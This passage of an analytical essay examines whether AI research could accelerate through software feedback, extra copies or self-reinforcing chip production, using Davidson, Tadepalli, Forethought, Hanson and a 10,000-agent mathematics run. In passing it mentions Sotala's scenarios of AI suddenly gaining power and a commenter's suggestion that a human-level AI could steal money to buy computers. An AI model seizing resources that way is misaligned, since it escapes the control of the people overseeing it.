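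Davidson finds a ceiling that low hard to believe, because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could improve every part of the process. They could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them as soon as the result was clear. A washing machine factory offers no comparable improvements. The manufacturing estimates also come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. And they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. When forecasters asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a company became as good as its best one, the median answer was that progress would be six times as fast.

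Davidson concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the ceiling is 32 times the current pace, but that assumes chips and labour have equal weight. If chips have a weight of two-thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of their share of spending, the ceiling falls to about eight times the current pace. Davidson considers a ceiling below ten implausible, so either σ is above 0.83 or the ceiling is lower than he considers plausible.

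His best argument is that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, as long as the experiments are on systems of the same ability as before. Both inputs then double, so it no longer matters how well one can replace the other, and the two-thirds cut to r disappears.

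Sceptics can answer that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the frontier, which better software does not increase if the company uses the savings to train more capable systems. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, yet software progress had not slowed. This is good evidence that the number of such experiments is not a strict bottleneck. But staff and total computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would miss the gains that appear only at larger scales.

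Researchers don't yet know how much they can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Researchers can therefore use small runs to predict how a known design will behave at a larger size, but using them to find a new design that will beat it at full size may be harder. Improvements to prompts and to the tools around a model need few chips to test, however, so a company short of chips could concentrate on those.

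Training time is another possible obstacle. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still train the new system with ten times as much effective compute. That would shorten the time between generations, but each generation would improve less.

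Despite the bottlenecks, Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at between 10% and 40%. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Progress could accelerate for some time without coming close to that, because a lower elasticity limits research more as the number of researchers grows. In the table above, 100 times as many researchers produce 6 times as much research at an elasticity of 0.83 and 10 times as much at an elasticity of 1. With a million times as many researchers, the figures are 24 and 1,000. Acceleration could therefore start on fixed hardware and later be limited by a shortage of chips, so a forecaster who saw it begin would not know how far it could go.

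### Tasks that AI cannot do

Tadepalli leaves experiments aside and drops the other assumption, that AI can do all the research. In the usual growth equation, enough mediocre researchers can always match an excellent one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is hard to believe because some of the work is beyond the students.

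Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Task coverage, which the paper calls "capability", is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. Tadepalli holds fixed the number of human researchers and the stock of chips that run AI workers. Tasks can partly replace one another, and the elasticity σ now describes substitution between tasks rather than between researchers and chips. Its baseline value is 0.61.

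Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more. The model gives the following amounts of research, measured in human researchers:

| | AI work equal to 9,000 researchers | AI work equal to 90,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 4,200 | 5,400 |
| AI can do 90% of tasks | 10,000 | 64,000 |

If AI becomes ten times as efficient but can still do only half the tasks, research rises by less than a third, because the people doing the other half cannot keep up. Even an unlimited supply of AI workers would raise research only to 5,900. If AI can instead do 90% of the tasks but is no more efficient, research reaches 10,000, the company's total number of human and AI workers. It would not rise further if AI learned to do the remaining tasks, because the same workers would just be divided among more tasks. The two improvements together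 raise research about fifteenfold.

To turn this into a test for acceleration, let A stand for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. As in the growth equation, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. There is a software explosion only if both of these are above 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

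coverage returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns are r, measured here for the supply of AI labour. Human-only tasks place a ceiling on research, and the coverage returns are the number of times this ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ceiling equals the number of human researchers divided by (1 − coverage)^(1/(1−σ)), so it rises steeply as coverage nears 100%. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

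In the model, adding AI workers without making them more capable can therefore advance research only so far, because the tasks they cannot do eventually become a bottleneck. This is true whether the extra workers come from better software or new chips. If AI becomes more capable but the stock of chips stays fixed, there may be too few copies to use its abilities on every task.

More chips can directly solve only one of these problems. If coverage grows fast enough but efficiency does not, a growing stock of chips supplies the missing AI workers, and progress settles at the steady hardware-driven rate from the growth equation. If coverage grows too slowly, running AI workers on more chips cannot prevent the slowdown. The company would have to hire more people or find another way to extend what AI can do. A larger training run, which also takes chips, might extend it, but the model does not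 include this.

### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli averages four estimates of AI efficiency progress and gets about 1.33 doublings a year. The number of staff at the leading AI companies, a proxy for research effort, has doubled about 1.24 times a year since late 2022. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.07, so each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain progress.

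Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers coverage from METR's time horizon. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. It then takes four steps:

1. The time horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023. Software's 46% share of this is about 1.28 doublings a year.
2. On METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. The human-only share therefore halves about 1.67 times a year.
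3. Dividing by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives about 4.3 doublings a year in the ceiling on research.
4. Dividing again by the 1.24 doublings in research effort gives coverage returns of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range:

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
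| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In 37% only the coverage condition held, in 7% only the efficiency condition, and in 7% neither. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a software explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency returns were smaller than coverage returns in 80% of the simulations, which is the more robust finding. A company with fixed hardware would therefore be more likely to run short of AI workers than of tasks they could do.

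Even so, the coverage estimate of 3.45 is less certain than it looks. The median in the simulations was only 2.01, because the ranges for some inputs extend further below the baseline than above it. The 60% figure comes from 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If all tasks over one hour are counted instead, each doubling of the time horizon would remove only about 30% of the remaining human work. Real research also includes projects that last for months, and deciding what to work on may not resemble a long test task.

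Learning the true speed of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty over whether the simulations explode, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

The four estimates that Tadepalli averages differ widely. Half the weight goes to a study of the falling price of running open models, which implies that efficiency grows 3.2× a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Used alone, it would give efficiency returns of 1.36. One-sixth goes to the scale-independent gains in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which are only 1.09× a year and would give returns of about 0.1. That estimate suits a world with fixed hardware, but it covers training AI rather than running it.

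Tadepalli's definition of efficiency also covers more than the number of copies. Doing the same task better at the same cost counts as an efficiency gain, even if the AI has become more intelligent in the narrow sense. An AI with better judgment than any human researcher would also raise efficiency, because people could already do the task, though less well. Tadepalli notes that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment. The model also doesn't describe what happens once AI can do everything, because in the model some tasks always remain for people.

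The model's most serious omission is computing power for training and experiments. Ho and Whitfill's method, from the dispute over bottlenecks, would count experiments as part of past research effort and give AI labour only a third of the weight. This would cut both of Tadepalli's baseline returns to about a quarter of their original values, leaving 0.27 for efficiency and 0.86 for coverage, so both conditions would fail. If experiments become cheaper as fast as AI workers do, most of this reduction disappears. The result therefore depends at least as much on how fast the cost of experiments falls, which the model leaves out, as on anything the model includes.

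### Where the loop stands now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies a similar test to the present, when AI still does only part of the research. It measures AI's abilities on Epoch AI's benchmark index. For progress to accelerate with all outside inputs fixed, a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came out. By this rough calculation, AI is speeding up its own development but could not yet keep the acceleration going without more chips or people. The 9% figure has been rising, so this could change soon.

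Better answers will probably require experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. If researchers with a tenth as many chips as the others found nearly as many improvements, a fixed stock of chips would be much less of an obstacle than the spending figures imply. Checking whether the improvements work in the largest models would still take a frontier-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

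## Estimating what more copies and faster running would add

The opposite thought experiment is to hold the quality of AI's thought fixed while the hardware grows. Extra computing power can be used to run more copies of a system, run each copy faster, or let each copy work longer on a problem. None of this requires AI to improve its own software, and chipmakers will keep making chips even if software progress stalls.

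Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes three ways AI could gain power suddenly. In a hardware overhang, computers are already more powerful than a human brain, but nobody knows how to use them well until a new algorithm lets them run thousands or millions of AIs. In a speed explosion, AI designs faster hardware and runs on it, so it finishes the next design sooner. In an intelligence explosion, an AI builds a qualitatively smarter AI, which builds a smarter one still.

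Only the intelligence explosion requires an improvement in the quality of thought, but Sotala adds that each process could set off the others. For example, a million copies from an overhang could work on designing faster chips, and the faster AIs might then work out how to build smarter ones. Correctly identifying a surge as hardware-driven therefore doesn't rule out a later intelligence explosion.

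### Spare hardware

Bostrom thought a hardware overhang could make takeoff faster. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, Grace replied, as she had to his point about ready-made content, that developers would probably have used up any spare hardware before their AI reached human level, and that the gain would come only once. If computers are cheap and can partly make up for poor software, a project that still isn't using many of them has missed an obvious improvement.

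One commenter replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike earlier attempts that extra hardware is useless until somebody finds it. The commenter conceded that we would then need a reason to expect such a sudden jump. Another suggestion was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more computers. That might matter to a small team, but much less to a large government project that already had the computers.

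Grace seems to have been right to doubt that hardware would lie idle. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Anyone running a new algorithm today would have to compete for chips that are already in use.

Training creates another kind of overhang, which this objection doesn't apply to. The forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, by a user called devrandom, illustrates it with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One of these chips can produce about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second when it runs many copies at once. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, a chip can run 50 copies, and the whole cluster can run about 1.2 million.

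The number is so high because training involves far more text than one copy could read. Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a single copy about 12,000 years at 40 tokens per second. A developer needs the cluster to make the model, so it can't have been used up beforehand, and it becomes free on the day training ends.

The post assumes that these ratios will still hold for the first human-level AI, but they might not. The post points out that a group of weaker models might reach human level sooner, with each "worker" using more hardware, which would leave less hardware to spare. The company might also need the cluster to train its next model or serve customers. Going from no copies to a million is an enormous change for one company, but a commenter remarked that the world already has eight billion human minds.

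*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the whole industry could run on the chips made over about two years. The estimate uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply. Agents based on today's best models, running day and night, could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works about as many hours as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so this is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using a more economical model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

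For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye warn that their figures count hours of work, which vary in quality. They also worry that demand may not grow fast enough to employ all these agents, whereas Sevilla expects a shortage of computing power. If Sevilla is right, a company that wants to run a million AI researchers will have to turn away a lot of paying work.

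### What cheaper computing buys

The number of copies a company can afford depends on how quickly the cost of running them falls. If it falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost under $1,000 in ten years.

Most of this fall comes from software. It combines a 1.5-fold annual gain in computing power per dollar with a roughly threefold gain in the efficiency of running models, which makes 4.5, and Genewein and colleagues use the rounder figure of 4. If software stood still, only the 1.5-fold gain would remain:

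| Years from now | Cost with better hardware and software | Cost with better hardware alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 6 | $244,000 | $88 million |
| 8 | $15,000 | $39 million |
| 10 | $950 | $17 million |

Over ten years, hardware improvements alone would make the job 58 times cheaper, compared with about a million times cheaper if software improved too. With hardware improvements alone, a job that initially cost a billion dollars would still be affordable only to large companies and governments. The distinction matters because buyers can't tell from a fall in price what caused it. Actual prices have fallen even faster than fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year, though part of that reflects competition between suppliers.

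The number of jobs a company can run grows faster than the price of each job falls, because companies also spend more every year. With a constant budget, a company could run 11 times as many jobs after six years of better chips. If its budget also grew 2.5× a year, as investment in AI hardware has over the past decade, it could run about 2,800 times as many. Genewein and colleagues exclude spending growth from their fourfold figure, so the figure does not depend on that rate continuing.

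The 1.5-fold figure is a long-run average for computing in general, and recent chips have improved faster at running AI agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, largely because of newer chips. A chip running a large model can spend much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so faster memory and connections help even when the chip does no more arithmetic per second.

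This large gain in capability did not require AI to think any better. A forecaster who tracked only raw computing power would have underestimated the gain, and might have attributed the difference to software.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved a famous problem in mathematics 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

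OpenAI first set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and on some easier problems. For the Navier–Stokes problem, it asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this result, and had its coding tool, Codex, collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

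The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, each averaged roughly 41 tokens per second. One agent writing at that speed would have needed about a century to produce the text that they produced in less than four days with the extra hardware.

It is much harder to tell how much the number of agents contributed to finding the proof. A thousand agents might have found it in the same 88 hours, if the other 9,000 were mostly repeating their work. Or a smaller team might have given up on the approach that eventually succeeded. OpenAI did not report trying the same problem with fewer agents, or with the same number of agents running an older model.

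The model was also new. OpenAI had been training it only since 28 August, described it as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and switched the agents to an improved version during the run. The Rundown AI noted that no controlled comparison shows how large the model's lead over Astra was. The number and quality of the agents were both unusual, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

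Human work also contributed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They had built flows that break down by combining infinitely many smooth layers, but the outside force in their examples was too irregular for the prize problem, so the agents had to find a version with a smooth force. OpenAI thought it unlikely that anonymized data from two other researchers' use of its products had helped improve the model, but could not rule it out.

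A note by METR (2026) on measuring the ability of models suggests a way to separate the number of agents from their quality. An evaluator chooses a target score and finds the minimum spending each model needs to reach it. If Astra could also have proved the result, but only with 100,000 agents, the new model's advantage on this problem would be a factor of ten in cost, which more hardware could make up. If Astra could not have found the proof at any cost, no amount of hardware would be enough.

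Quanta Magazine reports that the run cost several million dollars, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. Suppose it was $5 million. If the cost fell fourfold each year, repeating the run would cost about $5 after ten years. If only the hardware improved, it would cost about $87,000, which a university department might pay for an important problem but not for every problem its students think of. In either case, many more people could use the kind of intelligence that solved Navier–Stokes, even if nobody built a more intelligent system.

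### Where numbers and speed stop helping

More copies help most when each can make its own attempt and the answers are easy to check. Suppose an AI system solves 1% of the problems in a test. If every copy has an independent 1% chance on every problem, 100 copies have a 63% chance of solving any given one, and 1,000 copies almost certainly will. But the same score could mean that every copy solves the same 1% of the problems and always fails on the rest, in which case 1,000 copies would do no better than one.

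Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, but it is unclear where. Commenters under devrandom's post worried that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and one thought a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 would still fall far short of a much more advanced model. Others pointed out that a company can copy whatever one AI learns to all the rest, which it cannot do with people. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of identical models can achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts. They think today's groups of models gain mostly from working in parallel, while human organizations also gain from different specialists.

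Copies also duplicate each other's work. If the exponent λ in the growth equation is 0.5, a hundred times as many AI researchers get only ten times as much done.

Letting each copy work longer avoids some of this waste but also has limits. In METR's time horizon measurements, models had enough tokens for their success rate to level off, so further spending would have added little on those tasks. The METR note adds that performance on some tasks might never level off. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that graphs of the time horizon leave out what the work costs. If the cost of a task has risen faster than its length, developers have achieved part of the trend by spending more on each hour's worth of human work. More hardware could continue that part for a while without better models.

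Some work has to happen in order because each step depends on the result of the one before. Adding copies doesn't speed up this work, so it depends on how fast each copy runs. Speed is harder to increase than the number of copies. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, but they will not necessarily run a single copy twice as fast. Devrandom mentions a specialized chip from Groq that produces 300 tokens per second for a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, 7.5 times the assumed normal speed of 40. That gain is useful but tiny compared with the millionfold gain in the number of copies.

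Even very fast thinking leaves the other parts of a project as slow as before. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, of which the researchers spend 90 thinking and writing code and 10 waiting for an experiment:

| Change | Thinking and coding | Experiment | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days | 1× |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.9 days | 10 days | 10.9 days | 9.2× |
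| Thinking 10,000 times faster | 0.009 days | 10 days | 10.009 days | 9.99× |
| Thinking 100 times faster, experiment twice as fast | 0.9 days | 5 days | 5.9 days | 17× |

If thinking makes up 90% of a project and becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 9 times faster. The experiment that makes up the other 10% now takes 92% of the time, so another hundredfold gain in thinking speed would add little, while halving the length of the experiment would nearly double the pace. This is known as Amdahl's law. The writer Kevin Kelly has objected to Bostrom's argument on similar grounds, saying that progress would soon have to wait for slower processes however fast anyone thought.

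This matters more in some fields than in others. The Navier–Stokes agents needed no laboratory, and a computer could check their proof, so nearly all of the work could speed up. Genewein and colleagues note that weather, living organisms and economies are too complex to simulate precisely, so researchers have to observe them in real time. Chemical reactions and construction also take time. A tenfold speedup is therefore much more plausible in mathematics than in drug trials.

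Some problems would remain out of reach even if nobody had to wait for anything. A puzzle might have ten options at every step, only one sequence of choices that works, and no sign of success until the end. A million times as many copies could search only six steps deeper, because each extra step multiplies the possibilities by ten. A better researcher might notice a pattern that makes most of the search unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues observe that even in chess, progress came from searching more cleverly, since brute force alone was not enough. In Tadepalli's model of task coverage, research has the same limit, because extra workers eventually run into tasks that none of them can do.

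Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible "abstraction barrier". They imagine training a modern AI model on the usual amount of text, but limited to the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If today's models can't form new concepts, a million copies might not manage it either. But humans did get from pre-Newtonian science to relativity, with much the same brains throughout, by experimenting and building on each other's work for more than two centuries. The thought experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt one model working alone than a large group that could run experiments and keep the results.

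Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. They suggest a rough standard for superintelligence: a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Fifty thousand experts would put in 500,000 working years over that decade. By Li and Bye's lowest estimate, the agents that the coming chips can run could put in as many hours in little more than a day, though the obstacle would be getting useful work out of them.

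### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that running more AIs could transform technology even without a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software fast enough to keep progress going. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that the number of AIs the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of running them grows tenfold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

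They then make deliberately cautious assumptions about the ten years after that point. Power shortages stop any further growth in the size of training runs, no feedback loop appears, and other progress slows:

| | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10,000× |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000× |
| AI research effort | 10 million× |

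Research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress at today's pace into the decade. It has to grow that much because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. In their model, ten-million-fold growth would produce over three hundred years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold AI researchers back, but argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. AI researchers could also reuse old data, simulate some experiments, and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the ones they had to run. To be safe, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still well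 below the growth they project.

Fields depend on each other, which makes averaging across them less reassuring. Without better chips or laboratories, a century of progress in computer science would probably look quite different from the actual one. The tenfold allowance for physical obstacles is also a guess. If those obstacles work as they do in the 100-day project, they set a maximum pace for research that extra thinking cannot raise.

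The argument also relies on software progress more than it may appear to. The cautious scenario, which assumes no feedback loop, still includes a 10,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency even though training runs have stopped growing. That is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most past efficiency gains depended on larger training runs, although AI researchers might find new gains that do not.

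Without the software gains, AI's research effort grows only 1,000-fold. Humans supply half of the total effort at the start, so the total grows about 500-fold. This is a little short of the 600-fold growth needed for a century of progress, and far short of the 10,000-fold needed after allowing for slow experiments. A simple growth model that roughly reproduces MacAskill and Moorhouse's results, with the same tenfold allowance, gives about fifty years of progress in the decade from hardware alone. That is about five times today's pace, with no AI cleverer than those that first matched the human research effort.

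## Checking whether hardware growth could feed on itself

The estimate of fifty years of progress in a decade assumes that people keep adding hardware much as they do now. But AI workers could design chips, build chip factories and earn the money to pay for both. More hardware would then lead to still more hardware, and growth might accelerate even if no AI became smarter.

### Solomonoff's loop

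The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, research would go twice as fast and the cost would halve every two years.

Ord gives a simplified version in which AI researchers do all the work and run on the chips they improve, which makes them faster but not smarter. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. After four years, computing speed would be infinite.

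Solomonoff's own equations include money:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. A is set so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years. R is annual spending, and R = 1 would buy enough machines in a year, at the starting price, to match all the human researchers. With R = 1, the community becomes infinite in less than five years. With R = 0.1 this takes about 11 years, and with R = 0.01 it takes between 21 and 22. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve.

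Solomonoff thought infinity was "a bit high", but he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Most of this growth would come at the end. According to the equations, the community reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinite point, and a hundred times only six weeks before.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times as much science. Human scientists have to put their ideas into words to share them, while the parts of one large machine could share everything. If so, a larger machine would think better as well as do more. He offered no evidence for this, and today's AI agents still communicate largely in text.

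### How much the chips must improve

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much weaker the assumptions could be. He assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total computing power. If computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, each doubling of knowledge also doubles the rate of discovery, so the next doubling takes just as long and growth is exponential.

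If computing power grows as the square of knowledge, each doubling of knowledge makes discovery four times as fast. The next doubling takes half as long, as in Solomonoff's loop. Moravec suggested that computing power could grow this way if knowledge made each computer faster and increased the number of computers in the same proportion.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that if dx/dt = x^p, x becomes infinite in finite time for any p above 1. But the date depends heavily on p. If x starts at 1, it becomes infinite after 1 unit of time when p = 2, after 10 units when p = 1.1, and after 100 units when p = 1.01. If the unit is a decade, 100 units is a thousand years.

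But research usually gets harder. The 1999 mailing-list message *Re: Hans Moravec* quotes Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and more waste as people tried to coordinate more and more computers.

The history of chipmaking suggests that the increasing difficulty of research alone would not stop the loop. From 1971 to 2014, hardware capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. At that rate, each new doubling of speed needs about 15% more research than the last. Researchers who think twice as fast would finish it in 57% of the time the last one took, instead of 50%, and the simplified loop would reach infinite speed after 4.7 years instead of 4.

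Manufacturing is a more serious obstacle. Faster researchers can finish a chip design sooner, but they can't run on the new chips until a factory has made them. Suppose that, because of manufacturing, no doubling of speed can take less than six months. The doublings would take two years, one year, and six months each from then on. Speed would never become infinite, but it would then grow fourfold a year, far faster than the recent 1.5-fold annual growth in computing power per dollar.

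Physical limits would eventually end even this growth. Solomonoff pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers moved to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He wrote of undiscovered technologies that "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

### Better chips and more chips

Solomonoff's loop improves chips, but AI could also increase the number of chips by building more factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as separate feedback loops, alongside the loop in which AI improves its own software:

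| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| What AI would automate | Research at companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML | All the work of building and running chip factories, including mining the materials |
| Main delay | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | Years to build new factories |
| Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | About 65% | About 80% |
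| Possible gain before physical limits | About 1,000,000× | About 100,000× using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the chances leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The 65% for chip technology is based mainly on the same historical record, in which hardware doubled about five times for each doubling of research. Forethought lowers that figure for the future because past research also used more equipment, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. It expects only about a hundredfold gain from the current kind of chip. The full millionfold gain would require chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information.

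The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so with fixed technology, production grows exponentially at a constant rate. If the robots also improve robot technology, the growth rate rises. If minerals and energy become scarce faster than technology improves, it falls. Forethought considers acceleration more likely because innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Capturing all the sun's energy from space could raise the ceiling by another factor of a billion.

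The two ceilings in the table multiply to a hundred-billion-fold increase in computing power. At the recent growth rate of 2.5× a year, that would take about 28 years without any feedback. But sustaining that rate for so long would be very hard with human workers, because chip factories would need an ever larger share of the world's labour and money.

Combining the loops makes acceleration more likely. Forethought puts the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% if AI automates chip production too. In its gradual scenario, neither software alone nor software with chip technology can sustain acceleration, but all three loops together can. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, so the early years would look much like ordinary growth, but effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster.

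Forethought calls all of these combinations intelligence explosions because they could produce rapid gains in AI capabilities. If intelligence means only quality of thought, the name fits the hardware loops only if extra computing power makes individual systems think better, which Forethought assumes it does. If the past relationship between effective compute and ability continues, better chip technology could add about two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Chip production could add another two to five, though the higher figure would require energy from space.

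If companies used the new chips only to run more copies, Ord's term "labour explosion" would be more accurate. Tadepalli compares gains in AI efficiency to population growth among automated researchers, and the comparison suits extra chips even better. But companies that could build a thousand times as many chips would probably use them for larger training runs too. A hardware explosion would leave the quality of AI's thought unchanged only if larger training runs no longer improved it, or if something such as a law prevented those runs.

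### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

Robin Hanson has described the clearest case of very fast growth with minds of roughly human quality. He imagines an economy run by whole brain emulations, or "ems", which would be no smarter than the people they were copied from. Employers could train a few ems and copy the best as often as they liked.

Hanson (2015), in *Brain emulation economies*, explains why this would change the growth rate. Today, a country can double its machines much faster than its skilled workers, so many of the extra machines would have too few people to run them. In an em economy, factories can make workers as fast as they make machines.

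In a standard economic formula, Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, and doubling it again adds another 26%. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output each time. An economy that can keep doubling both can therefore grow exponentially by making more of the same things, until it runs short of materials or space.

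Hanson thinks such an economy might double in a month, a week or even less, compared with about 15 years for today's world economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he bases a similar estimate on history:

| Economy | Approximate doubling time | Speed-up over the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250× |
| Industry | 15 years | About 60× |

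Hanson reasons that another speed-up of 60 to 250 times would reduce the doubling time to between a week and a month, but his figures give about three weeks to three months. Two past transitions are also weak evidence for the size of a third, especially since estimates of economic growth in prehistory are uncertain.

His economic argument is stronger, and he gives three reasons to expect faster growth. Factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which he thinks could double or quadruple growth rates by itself. The cost of these workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. And as the economy grew faster, more money and people would go into improving computers. He adds that the forecast only requires machines to do most important mental work as well as people do, and does not depend on how fast they become more intelligent.

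This reasoning shows that growth could be much faster, but not that the doubling time would be weeks. The doubling time depends on how quickly factories can produce everything they need to build more factories, including power stations, machine tools and chips.

Hanson also explains why growth might change suddenly. He pictures human work as a landscape, with a rising sea covering the tasks that machines do better. If many tasks lie at almost the same height, a small rise in the sea floods them all. He expects this to happen with ems, because they would be about as good as people at nearly everything. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and today's AI systems have far more uneven abilities. They may take over tasks more gradually and leave some for people for a long time, which would weaken the effect.

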